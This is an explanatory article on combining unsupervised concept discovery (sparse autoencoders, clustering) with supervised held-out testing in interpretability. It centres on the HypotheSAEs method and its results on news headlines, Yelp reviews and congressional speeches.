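# Unsupervised discovery and supervised testing of concepts in interpretability research

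## What discovery and confirmation mean in interpretability, and how each fails alone

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they produce their outputs. Engineers specify how a network trains but not what it will represent afterwards, so researchers have to inspect the trained network to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and study what each part does, or they can start from a list of concepts and look for the parts that correspond to them. A concept here is a property of an input that a person can state in words and judge present or absent, such as "mentions a dog" or "is in French".

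Some researchers now combine discovery and confirmation. An unsupervised method, which needs no labelled examples, proposes concepts, and a supervised step then tests them against labels on fresh data. People also use this sequence to learn about a large collection of texts rather than about a neural network, for instance to find out why some headlines attract more clicks than others.

### Activations, embeddings, probes and clusters

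A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for a given input. An embedding is a single vector that a pretrained model produces to represent a whole text, and texts with similar content usually get similar embeddings. People can't interpret either kind of vector directly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, that a single neuron in a language model tends to encode many concepts at once, so reading a vector entry by entry reveals little.

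A probe is a simple supervised classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled concept. In the notation of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, $f$ is the model under study and $f_l(x)$ its activation at layer $l$ for the input $x$. The probe $g$ takes that activation and returns a guess at the label:

$$\hat{z} = g(f_l(x))$$

Training changes only $g$ and leaves the model $f$ fixed. If $g$ predicts the concept accurately on examples it was not trained on, the activation contains information about the concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this work peaked between 2016 and 2019, when it produced a long catalogue of the grammatical and semantic information present in activations.

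Clustering groups vectors that lie close together, without using labels, and a person then reads each group's members to see what they share. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a critique of empirical research in machine learning, that some methods define clusters as the peaks of a mixture of normal distributions and others as connected regions of the data, and that nobody knows whether both definitions identify the same real groups. Many clustering methods also assign each text to only one group, even though a text can be sarcastic, about trains and in French at the same time.

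### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations or embeddings from a few active units out of a large set, again without labels. Each unit is a latent; it is active on some inputs and zero on most. In the widely used top-k version, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), the number of active latents is fixed at $k$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the encoder, the decoder and the reconstruction loss as

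$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the input vector with $d$ entries, $z$ holds the values of the $n$ latents, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned shift. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then sums the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, one per latent, each weighted by its latent's value. Training adjusts the matrices and the shift until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ on average over many inputs. It needs no labels because the input is its own target. Earlier SAEs let any number of latents be active and added a penalty on the sum of their values. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty partly because it shrinks every active value toward zero.

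In a toy example with three latents, the vectors have two entries, $k = 1$, $b_{\mathrm{pre}} = 0$, and the decoder columns are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, an arrangement that *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses for real sentence embeddings. The input $x = (0.5, 0.7)$ gets the scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.86. Only the largest is kept, so $z = (0, 0, 0.86)$, the reconstruction is $(0.516, 0.688)$ and the loss is 0.0004. The input $(0.9, 0.1)$ activates the first latent instead. Without the third latent, the best available reconstruction of $x$ would be $(0, 0.7)$, with a loss of 0.25. If many texts lie along that third direction because they have something in common, a latent pointing the same way greatly lowers the total loss, and training tends to produce one.

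These equations do not attach words to a latent. A person or a language model has to read the texts that activate the latent and write a description of what it responds to.

### What a probe misses

In an invented example, a consumer group has 10,000 restaurant reviews, each with a rating from one to five stars, and wants to know what in the text goes with a low rating. The rating is the target variable, the outcome that the concepts should predict. Staff label a thousand reviews for bad food, slow service and high prices, and train a probe for each concept on a language model's activations. The probes reach 95% accuracy. Staff then run them on the remaining reviews and find that those complaining of slow service have ratings 0.7 stars lower on average than the others.

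Several hundred of the angriest reviews, however, complain that the restaurant added a charge to the bill without asking. Nobody labelled this complaint, so no probe detects it. Even with 100% accuracy, the probes for food, service and prices would not reveal the charge.

One built-in limit of probing, according to Belinkov, is that the researcher must choose the property in advance. This restricts the work to properties that have already been annotated, often only in English, and that seem relevant beforehand, which can bias the conclusions. He cites Michael, Botha and Tenney, who tried to loosen this constraint by learning clusters useful for predicting a given property. They found familiar categories, such as personhood, and others that standard datasets do not label. The same limit applies when probes are used to grade other methods. Gao and colleagues checked whether their SAEs had recovered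 61 known concepts, but conceded that the check relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

If the consumer group skipped the concepts and trained a model to predict stars directly from the embedding, the prediction might well draw on the unrequested charge, but the result would be a list of weights on hundreds of unnamed numbers. Even if the model predicted ratings well, the group would have nothing to tell restaurants. Peng and colleagues describe a gap of this kind between prediction and explanation, and warn that accurate models in healthcare have repeatedly turned out to rely on spurious features.

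### What an unsupervised method leaves unsorted

Suppose the group instead trains an SAE with 2,000 latents on embeddings of the reviews. One latent is active on complaints about the unrequested charge. The other 1,999 are a problem because every latent is a candidate, which the discovery step proposes and no independent test has yet confirmed. Published SAEs produce far more candidates. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4.

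Some candidates are noise. Some latents in a large SAE never become active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% were inactive in runs without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Inactive latents are easy to spot, but latents that only seem relevant to the question are harder. If all 2,000 latents were unrelated to the ratings, a conventional 5% significance threshold would still flag about a hundred. Low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee meaning either. Gao and colleagues remark that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure worth examining. Caution is warranted even with latents that people find easy to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that in several settings SAEs trained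 on randomised language models scored about as well on interpretability as SAEs trained on real ones.

Other candidates are real but mislabeled. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored high because the scoring method rewarded descriptions for covering the cases where the unit was active and barely penalized them for covering others. They expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

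Many discovered concepts are also irrelevant to the researcher's question. Among the latents of an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, Peng and colleagues list "Postal Service or postal reform" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn". Both may describe the speeches correctly, but a political scientist who wants to know what separates the parties has to sort through latents like these first.

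The SAE gives little help with the sorting. Herrmann and colleagues quote a standard textbook as saying that unsupervised learning has no direct measure of success. A second training run may not settle the matter either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that individual latents can differ between independently trained SAEs while the broader subspaces they occupy recur. Researchers therefore have to rely on human judgement, and people tend to favour appealing explanations. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, observes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative impressions, which invites cherry-picking.

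### Proposing first, testing afterwards

Statisticians call these two kinds of work exploratory and confirmatory research. Herrmann and colleagues describe exploratory research as an open-ended search for patterns in unfamiliar areas that ends in specific hypotheses, and confirmatory research as a test of an existing hypothesis with a design fixed beforehand. They argue that most empirical machine learning research is exploratory but is mistaken for confirmatory.

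In the review example, the group would first set aside 3,000 reviews that play no part in discovery, selection or naming. It would train the SAE on the other 7,000, without the ratings. It would then select the latents whose values are associated with high or low ratings, read the reviews on which each is active, and write a description of each latent. HypotheSAEs, a system that proposes hypotheses about what predicts an outcome in a set of texts, follows the same sequence of proposing, selecting and naming. Finally, annotators who see only the descriptions would mark which of the 3,000 held-out reviews each one fits, and the group would compare the ratings.

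The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example. The third column compares reviews that activate the latent with all others. The fourth compares held-out reviews that fit the description with those that do not.

| Reviews on which the latent is active | Description | Difference in stars, 7,000 reviews | Difference in stars, 3,000 held-out reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about a charge added unasked | "Mentions an unrequested charge" | −1.2 | −1.0 |
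| Queues for a table at popular places | "Complains of slow service" | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Eleven reviews with little in common | "Mentions a celebration" | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Reviews that name a pasta shape | none written | 0.0 | not tested |

The effect of the unrequested charge holds up in the test, but the effect of the celebration disappears. The celebration was a false discovery, meaning a candidate declared real although the claimed effect does not exist. The pasta latent was not tested because it was unrelated to ratings.

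The slow service row shows how testing can catch a mislabeled latent. The latent responded to queues outside popular restaurants, which go with good ratings, but whoever named it read "waiting" as a complaint. The held-out reviews contradict the resulting hypothesis that complaints of slow service go with higher ratings. Had the group tested the latent's own values on those reviews, it would probably have found the positive difference again and published it under the wrong name. Peng and colleagues make the general point that once a concept has a description, researchers can annotate the data for it directly, without using the activations, so they can catch errors caused by an unreliable latent.

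Supervised methods can serve discovery as well as confirmation. The selection step above uses the ratings but still belongs to discovery. A researcher who trains probes for fifty concepts at every layer and reports the most striking result is also exploring, however many labels the probes use.

According to a 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, exploratory and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing, because graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model against data. Herrmann and colleagues also call the sharp division an oversimplification and prefer a continuum. Under either view, the group still needs new data to test a pattern it found in 7,000 reviews, because the pattern will still be there if it checks the same 7,000 again.

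### Claims about a dataset and claims about a model

"Reviews that mention an unrequested charge have lower ratings" is a claim about a dataset. An embedding model and an SAE helped find it, but the claim does not refer to them, and annotated reviews with their ratings are enough to test it.

Suppose a booking site uses a language model to predict star ratings from review text, and someone claims that the model predicts fewer stars because a review mentions an unrequested charge. Held-out ratings cannot settle this claim about the model, which might be reacting only to the angry wording that often comes with such complaints. To test the claim, researchers need to intervene by changing the relevant latent or direction inside the model and measuring how the predicted rating changes. The latent must come from that model's own activations, because one found in another model's embeddings would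 not show how this model works.

Probes fall between discovery and confirmation. A successful probe supports the claim that a model's activations contain certain information, but Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network represents from information that its later computations use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows that a model can represent information its training task doesn't require. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on versions of the task that made a chosen linguistic property irrelevant to the answer. Probes still recovered the property, sometimes with about 80% accuracy, and did roughly as well as on models trained on ordinary data.

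The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a model may rely on a pattern that does not hold in the reviews at hand or that reflects a quirk of its own training data. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the outside world, which need evidence gathered independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues set standards of evidence for each kind of claim. They ask for performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline to support a claim about prediction, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect to support one about a mechanism, with further controls before they call the evidence strong.

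*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. This matters because a sentence like "the model has a feature for unrequested charges" could rest on an intervention, on a probe, or on someone reading a dozen reviews.

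## A complete run: from news headlines to tested hypotheses

Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing articles, often wrote several headlines for one article, showed each visitor one of them at random and counted the clicks. The records are public, and several research groups have used them to study what makes people click. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran their system, HypotheSAEs, on these records. It returns short descriptions, each with a claim about how the target variable, here clicks, varies in the dataset. One such claim is that headlines that ask the reader a question get fewer clicks.

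Movva and colleagues grouped the headlines by experiment, which gave 14,128 groups. From each group they kept the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates, put the two in random order as a pair (A, B), and labelled the pair 1 if A had the higher click rate and 0 if B did. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,400 for the held-out set, with no headline appearing in both the training and held-out data. They made the held-out set large so that the final test could detect small effects.

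Both headlines in a pair lead to the same article, so the quality of the article can't explain why one of them won. This is an advantage over restaurant reviews or political speeches. But Upworthy randomised whole headlines, so a headline phrased as a question may also be shorter or gloomier than its rival, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

### Training without clicks

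A pretrained model from OpenAI first turns every headline into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. A top-k SAE then trains on the embeddings of all distinct headlines in the training set. This SAE adds two things to the equations given earlier. It sets negative latent values to zero, and it uses an extra loss term that trains latents that have been inactive for 256 steps to fit the active latents' reconstruction error, so that fewer latents stay inactive.

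The total number of latents and the number active at once control how fine-grained the candidates are. In Movva and colleagues' example of restaurant reviews, an SAE with 16 latents, four of them active per review, might have one latent for any mention of price. With 32 latents, it might have separate ones for high and low prices, and with eight active per review, it could also represent minor traits such as the number of exclamation marks. For the headlines, they trained one SAE with 256 latents (eight active) and another with 32 (four active), then pooled all 288 latents to get both narrow and broad candidates. SAEs this small suffice because they only need to cover one kind of text.

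Movva and colleagues trained both SAEs without click data, but they used clicks to help choose the SAEs' size. For each size, they fitted a predictor of the target, and they kept the size whose predictor did best on the validation pairs. Only the training of the SAEs is therefore unsupervised, and the researchers used labels to choose the size, select latents, and run the held-out test.

This still protects against one kind of error. A chance pattern in the click data can affect which of the 288 latents the researchers pick, but it cannot shape the latents.

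The protection makes predictions worse, because an SAE learns whatever helps it rebuild headlines, which may not be what makes people click. Movva and colleagues measured the difference with the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC of a predictor that used all 288 latents was 0.08 lower than that of one that used the embeddings directly. Larger SAEs did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train them.

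### Selecting and naming twenty latents

The next step picks the latents that predict which headline won. For each pair $i$, the researchers subtract the latent values of headline B from those of headline A, which gives a vector $\Delta z_i$. They then fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, also known as the Lasso:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_i,\ \sigma(\Delta z_i\cdot\beta)\big)+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

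Here $y_i$ is the label, $\beta$ holds one coefficient per latent, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability that A won. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is large when the predicted probability is far from the label. The last term is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A latent keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than its coefficient adds to the penalty. All other coefficients become exactly zero.

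In an invented pair, headline A activates a latent for surprise at 0.8, headline B activates a latent for questions at 0.5, and both activate a latent for animals at 0.6. The differences, A minus B, are 0.8, −0.5 and 0, so the shared subject doesn't affect the prediction. If the coefficients for surprise and questions are 0.9 and −0.6, the weighted sum is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, and the predicted probability that A won is 0.73.

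A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer nonzero coefficients, so the researchers decide beforehand how many hypotheses they want, $H$, and search for a $\lambda$ that leaves exactly that many latents. For the headlines, $H$ was 20. A simpler method is to score each latent separately by its correlation with the target. *HypotheSAEs*, the code documentation by Movva, Peng and colleagues, recommends correlation as fast and easy to understand, and describes the Lasso as slower but better at handling latents that overlap.

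GPT-4o then named the 20 latents. For each latent, the researchers gave it ten headlines from the top fifth of the latent's positive values and ten on which the latent was only weakly active. They asked for a concrete feature that the first group had and the second lacked, as specific as possible while still true of the whole first group. They generated three descriptions per latent, had the smaller GPT-4o-mini judge which headlines fit each one, and kept the description that best predicted where the latent was strongly active. The naming step does not use click data. It assumes that a good description of a predictive latent will itself be predictive, and Movva and colleagues prove a bound to that effect.

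### Testing the descriptions

From here on the latents no longer matter. GPT-4o-mini read each held-out headline together with one description at a time and judged whether the headline fitted it, with the instruction to answer no when uncertain. For 20 descriptions and 4,400 pairs, this comes to as many as 176,000 judgements. The researchers then fitted one regression with all 20 concepts at once:

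$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma\Big(\alpha+\sum_{j=1}^{20}\gamma_j a_j\Big)$$

The $a_j$ are the annotations, and each $\gamma_j$ measures what concept $j$ adds to the prediction once the other 19 are known. A hypothesis counted as significant if its coefficient had a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This division is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false positives among the 20 tests at or below 5%.

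Fifteen of the 20 hypotheses passed. The table shows eight of them in shortened form. The separation score is the target's average where the concept is present minus its average where the concept is absent, so a score of +0.16 means roughly that headlines with the concept won 16 percentage points more often.

| Concept in the headline | Separation score | AUC of this concept alone |
|---|---|---|
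| Photography or images | +0.26 | 0.51 |
| Situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 | 0.58 |
| Being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 | 0.56 |
| A woman and her personal journey | +0.14 | 0.52 |
| A question put directly to the reader | −0.12 | 0.53 |
| Collective human responsibility | −0.13 | 0.56 |
| Environmental issues | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Actions that benefit a community | −0.16 | 0.53 |

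Photography has the largest effect, but its AUC is barely above chance, as expected for a concept that few headlines contain. Discomfort has a smaller effect per headline but predicts clicks better overall. All 20 concepts together reach an AUC of 0.69, so the list still leaves out most of what determines clicks.

Some of the fifteen overlap. A description about surprising actions or outcomes passed (+0.13), as did "surprised, shocked or unprepared". Headlines about a man also did better (+0.11), though by slightly less than those about a woman. Perhaps readers are attracted to stories about one person of either sex, a concept that is not on the list.

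A p-value above 0.0025 does not show why each of the five hypotheses failed. The association in the training data may have been a coincidence, GPT-4o may have described the latent badly, or the concept may predict clicks but add no predictive information beyond the other 19.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody has a correct list of hypotheses for real headlines, so Movva and colleagues also built datasets where they knew the correct list. One of them, Wiki, contains 11,979 Wikipedia articles in 69 categories assigned by editors, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*. An article got the label 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common categories and 0 otherwise, so a perfect method would return those five categories. A harder version used the 15 most common categories. The researchers labeled a second dataset, Bills, in the same way, using the five most common subtopics among roughly 21,000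 bills from the US Congress. They set aside 2,000 texts from each dataset for validation and 2,000 for the test.

They paired each returned description with one true category, choosing the pairing that gave the strongest correlations overall, and scored the pairs on F1 and surface similarity. F1 combines the share of texts fitting the description that belong to the category with the share of texts in the category that fit the description. It equals 1 only if both shares are 100%. For surface similarity, GPT-4o rated each pair 1 if the description and category meant the same thing, 0.5 if they were related, and 0 if they were unrelated.

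HypotheSAEs recovered the *Simpsons* category almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.92. For roads in the northeastern United States it returned "is about a New York State Route", which is too narrow (F1 0.71), and for battles since 1800 it returned historical battles of any period (F1 0.36). A language model gave "hurricanes or tropical storms" full marks for surface similarity with Atlantic tropical cyclones, but the description picked out many of the wrong texts and its F1 was only 0.52.

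Movva and colleagues compared the results with three other methods. BERTopic clusters embeddings into topics, NLParam trains a small network to predict the target and then names its units, and HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from labelled examples. The mean F1 scores were:

| Method | Wiki, 5 categories | Wiki, 15 categories | Bills, 5 subtopics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
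| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

HypotheSAEs also had the highest AUC on all three, between 0.84 and 0.89. On Bills, BERTopic scored higher on surface similarity, 0.88 to 0.78, and the two methods' F1 scores were almost equal. These tests suit a topic model like BERTopic because every correct answer is a topic. They are less useful for measuring how well a method finds concepts of tone or style, which matter a lot for headlines.

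### Results on real data

Besides the headlines, Movva and colleagues used two larger datasets. Yelp contains restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars. They drew 200,000 reviews for training and 10,000 each for validation and the held-out test. Congress contains speeches from 2005 to 2007, with the speaker's party as the target. They cut long speeches into ten-sentence chunks, which gave 114,000 chunks for training, 16,000 for validation and 12,000 for the held-out test. The SAEs had 1,024 latents for Yelp and 4,096 for Congress. Every method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and all went through the same held-out test.

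The table shows the number of significant hypotheses and, in brackets, how well all 20 together predict the target. For Yelp, the bracketed figure is $R^2$, the share of variation in ratings that the regression accounts for.

| Method | Headlines (AUC) | Yelp ($R^2$) | Congress (AUC) | Total significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 of 60 |
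| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 of 60 |

Chance cannot account for the 45. If none of the 60 hypotheses had any effect, the expected number below the threshold would be 0.15.

HypotheSAEs leads the other methods by nearly two to one in the number of significant hypotheses, but the differences in AUC are only a few hundredths, and HypoGeniC predicts Yelp ratings slightly better. The count comes from a joint regression, which penalises overlap, so two true hypotheses with nearly the same meaning can both miss the significance threshold. The 17 HypoGeniC hypotheses that failed on the headlines are therefore not necessarily false. Movva and colleagues chose this count because they wanted to reward variety. HypoGeniC also ran with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for HypotheSAEs, which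 complicates the comparison.

A concept can also pass when its effect is small. In Congress, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" passed with a separation score of 0.01. Republicans and Democrats talked about growth almost equally often, and the difference appears only after the regression adjusts for the other 19 concepts. Criticism of the administration's handling of the Iraq war was a strong marker of a Democratic speaker, with a score of −0.45. The strongest Republican marker was "I ask unanimous consent" (+0.30), a stock phrase associated with whichever party holds the majority.

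Movva and colleagues also checked whether the hypotheses added anything to published findings. In 2024 Batista and Ross had used a language model to propose five hypotheses about the same headlines and validated them with human annotators. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs to those five raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant alongside the older five. For Congress, they used a list by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy of 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. HypotheSAEs produced 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those 33 to the phrases raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74, and 28 remained significant with the phrases in the regression. Longer lists have an advantage in such comparisons, but the new hypotheses are also easier to interpret. For example, Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, but the phrase alone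 doesn't show whether they were for or against them. The corresponding hypothesis is that Democrats criticised them.

HypotheSAEs has done less well in later comparisons by other groups. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately a language model predicts the target when given each method's hypotheses. On news headlines, accuracy was 61.9% with HypotheSAEs, 63.2% with HypoGeniC and 68.2% with no hypotheses. Their headline task had fewer than a thousand examples, which is little data for training an SAE. On Congress, which had 40,000 training examples, HypotheSAEs was slightly ahead at 73.9%, compared with 72.6% for HypoGeniC and 73.7% with no hypotheses. *HypoForge* (2026) measured how well each method covered a set of reference hypotheses. The hit rate was 0.208 for HypotheSAEs,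 0.472 for HypoGeniC and 0.516 for plain prompting without examples.

Each paper introduces a rival system that performs best in that paper's own comparison. The good results of plain prompting are also ambiguous. Sengupta and colleagues suspect that the headline task is well represented in language models' training data, in which case the model could be recalling what is known about clicks rather than discovering anything in the headline data.

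*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) calls HypotheSAEs the state of the art but reports a weakness in its selection step. The researchers compared two collections of bills that differed in many ways, looking for the differences within social policy. When social policy bills were rare in one collection, selection with the plain Lasso recovered these differences with an F1 of 0.23. A version that took the policy area into account reached 0.53 with the same kind of SAE latents. The SAE had produced candidates for the differences within social policy, but the plain Lasso selected differences that were more common overall.

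### Cost of the search and of the test

HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes to produce 20 hypotheses on Congress and cost $1.29 at January 2025 prices. HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02, and NLParam took 15 hours and cost $69.92, even though Movva and colleagues gave these two only 20,000 of the 114,000 training examples. Running either on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would have cost over $500. Both methods have a language model judge candidate hypotheses on every training text. HypotheSAEs instead selects among latents using their values, which take almost no compute to produce, and calls a language model only to name the 20 selected latents and check the names. BERTopic was cheaper, at three minutes and 19 cents. HypotheSAEs can match that price by generating one description per latent instead of choosing among three. With that change, 14 hypotheses on Congress passed instead of 15.

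These figures cover only the search, not the held-out test. Movva and colleagues give the cost of both in the documentation for their code, which now uses newer models. Finding hypotheses in 20,000 Yelp reviews costs about $0.40. Testing 20 of those hypotheses on 2,000 held-out reviews takes 40,000 judgements and costs $3.50, nearly nine times as much. A researcher short of money will be tempted to annotate fewer texts for the test, but a smaller test misses more weak effects.

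### Hypotheses that restate the target

HypoGeniC's narrow win on Yelp came from hypotheses like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". Reviews that fit this description are rated 2.42 stars lower than the rest, and the description alone accounts for 67% of the variation in ratings. Movva and colleagues object that this hypothesis essentially restates the prediction task. Star ratings and statements of disappointment both express how satisfied the reviewer was, so a restaurant owner who already has the ratings learns nothing from the hypothesis.

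The held-out test cannot filter out a hypothesis that restates the target variable, because the hypothesis is true. It will pass on any new set of reviews, usually with a better score than informative hypotheses get. Peng and colleagues describe the task as finding open-ended concepts that predict a target variable, and a restatement fits that description.

It can also make an informative hypothesis fail the test in a joint regression. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 reviews express disappointment and average 1.8 stars, while the other 700 average 4.5. Sixty of the disappointed reviewers complain about an unrequested charge, and their reviews also average 1.8 stars, about two stars below the average of all other reviews. But if the regression also includes "expresses disappointment", the coefficient for the charge is zero, because those 60 reviews are no lower than the other disappointed ones.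 The hypothesis about the charge then fails the test, even though the charge may be why those 60 people were disappointed.

HypotheSAEs' list for Yelp is better in this respect. It includes food poisoning (−2.32 stars), dishonest business practices (−2.48) and rude or aggressive staff (−2.37), all of which a restaurant could address. But about five of the 15 significant hypotheses nearly restate the rating: extreme enthusiasm, enthusiastic exclamation marks, plans to return, calling something the best, and calling it mediocre. Six more are variations on bad service or unpleasant staff. Dropping the restatements and merging the variations leaves perhaps five distinct findings. The naming prompt already included an instruction to prefer concrete attributes to abstract ones. But a prompt can only change how GPT-4o describes a latent, and an accurate description of a latent that responds to enthusiasm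 will still mention enthusiasm.

This problem is more serious for some targets than for others. Reviewers express their opinion in the text as well as in the star rating, so it is easy to find hypotheses that just restate the rating. Clicks come from other people after the headline is written, and none of the 15 headline hypotheses amounts to "people will click on this". The congressional speeches fall in between. Speakers who criticise Republican leadership tend to be Democrats (−0.45), but such criticism is close to a definition of belonging to the other party. Democrats also mention key figures of the civil rights movement more often (−0.22), which doesn't follow from the definition.

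Someone who knows the subject has to sort these out. One practical check is whether a person could establish that a description applies without learning the author's verdict, which is possible for a case of food poisoning but not for disappointment. Researchers can apply this check to the 20 descriptions before running the regression and drop those that fail, so they don't crowd out the rest.

Even a specific hypothesis may already be known. Sengupta and colleagues asked five senior academics to review 25 hypotheses that their system produced about persuasion in online debates. The reviewers considered most of them worth pursuing. They objected to the others because the effects were intuitive, and found no fault with the method. Sengupta and colleagues also searched the literature for all their datasets and found that earlier research had documented about 60% of the hypotheses that passed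 their statistical tests.

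## Choosing the method that proposes candidate concepts

HypotheSAEs takes its candidates from an SAE, but the held-out test works on any list of descriptions. The source of the candidates still matters because the test can only confirm or reject descriptions on the list. If no candidate mentions the unrequested charge, the consumer group with the restaurant reviews will not learn about it.

### Clusters, bottlenecks and prompts

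BERTopic clusters text embeddings and treats each cluster as a topic. To turn topics into hypotheses, Movva and colleagues used the Lasso to select the topics that predict the target, then had a language model name each one using sample documents and the topic's top terms.

BERTopic assigns each text to at most one topic, so it groups reviews by their dominant theme. On Yelp that theme was often the cuisine, and BERTopic's significant hypotheses include separate complaints about sushi, Chinese dishes, Italian dishes, pizza orders and breakfast. Any kind of restaurant can add a charge to the bill, so reviews about added charges might be scattered across these clusters without forming their own. Clustering can also return the same subject twice. In the Wikipedia test, BERTopic produced redundant hypotheses about state highways and none about battles.

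NLParam uses the target from the start. It trains a neural network to predict the target from embeddings through a bottleneck, a layer with only a few units. A language model proposes descriptions for each unit and marks which training texts fit them. NLParam keeps a description only if these annotations improve the prediction. Movva and colleagues ran ten rounds of this, with three candidate descriptions per unit.

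The bottleneck learns to represent whatever predicts the target, but nothing in its training makes each unit correspond to a single concept. One unit could respond to food poisoning, rude staff and unrequested charges, because all three go with low ratings. Any short description of all three would be vague. NLParam's hypotheses for Congress do tend to be vague, such as "addresses a critical national issue" and "employs emotional or dramatic language".

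HypoGeniC doesn't use embeddings. It gives a language model a task description and some labelled examples, and the model proposes hypotheses. HypoGeniC scores these on further examples, then uses the examples they predict incorrectly to prompt for new hypotheses. It needs little data. The original HypoGeniC experiments used 200 training examples, compared with 4,748 for NLParam. But a language model can process only a limited number of examples at a time, so it may never get enough cases of a rare complaint to detect it. HypoGeniC also tends to produce obvious hypotheses. Of its twelve significant hypotheses on Yelp, three are about disappointment and three about poor service.

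### Training an SAE or reusing one

An SAE trained on the dataset can represent several concepts in one review, but it tends to learn those that help reconstruct the embeddings. If one review in 500 mentions an unrequested charge and the mention barely changes the embedding, a latent for another cuisine may reduce the training loss more than a latent for the charge.

Researchers can also reuse an SAE already trained on a language model's activations over general text. Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. Peng and colleagues list latents from general text such as "Meningitis symptoms", "Byzantine Empire" and "Something that ends in 'it'". Because the SAE is already trained, it can propose candidates even when the researcher has only a few hundred texts. But it may have no latent for a distinction that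 matters only in restaurant reviews. It also usually produces a separate set of latent values for each token (a word or word fragment), so a 200-token review gives 200 sets, which the researcher has to combine or choose from.

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, propose pretraining an SAE on embeddings of a large collection, then using a smaller dataset only to choose and group the relevant latents. They applied a pretrained text SAE to captions of 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints and traced how the prints' subjects changed over time. Domestic scenes, for instance, were most common between 1780 and 1804 and declined afterwards.

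### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata also show that an SAE can be understood as a topic model. The classic topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. A review might be 70% service and 30% price, with each word drawn from one of those two topics. Fitting the model means inferring the topics and their proportions from the words.

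Girrbach and Akata replace the words with directions in embedding space. In their model, the embedding $D$ of a document is a sum of $N$ contributions plus noise:

$$D=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n w_n+\varepsilon$$

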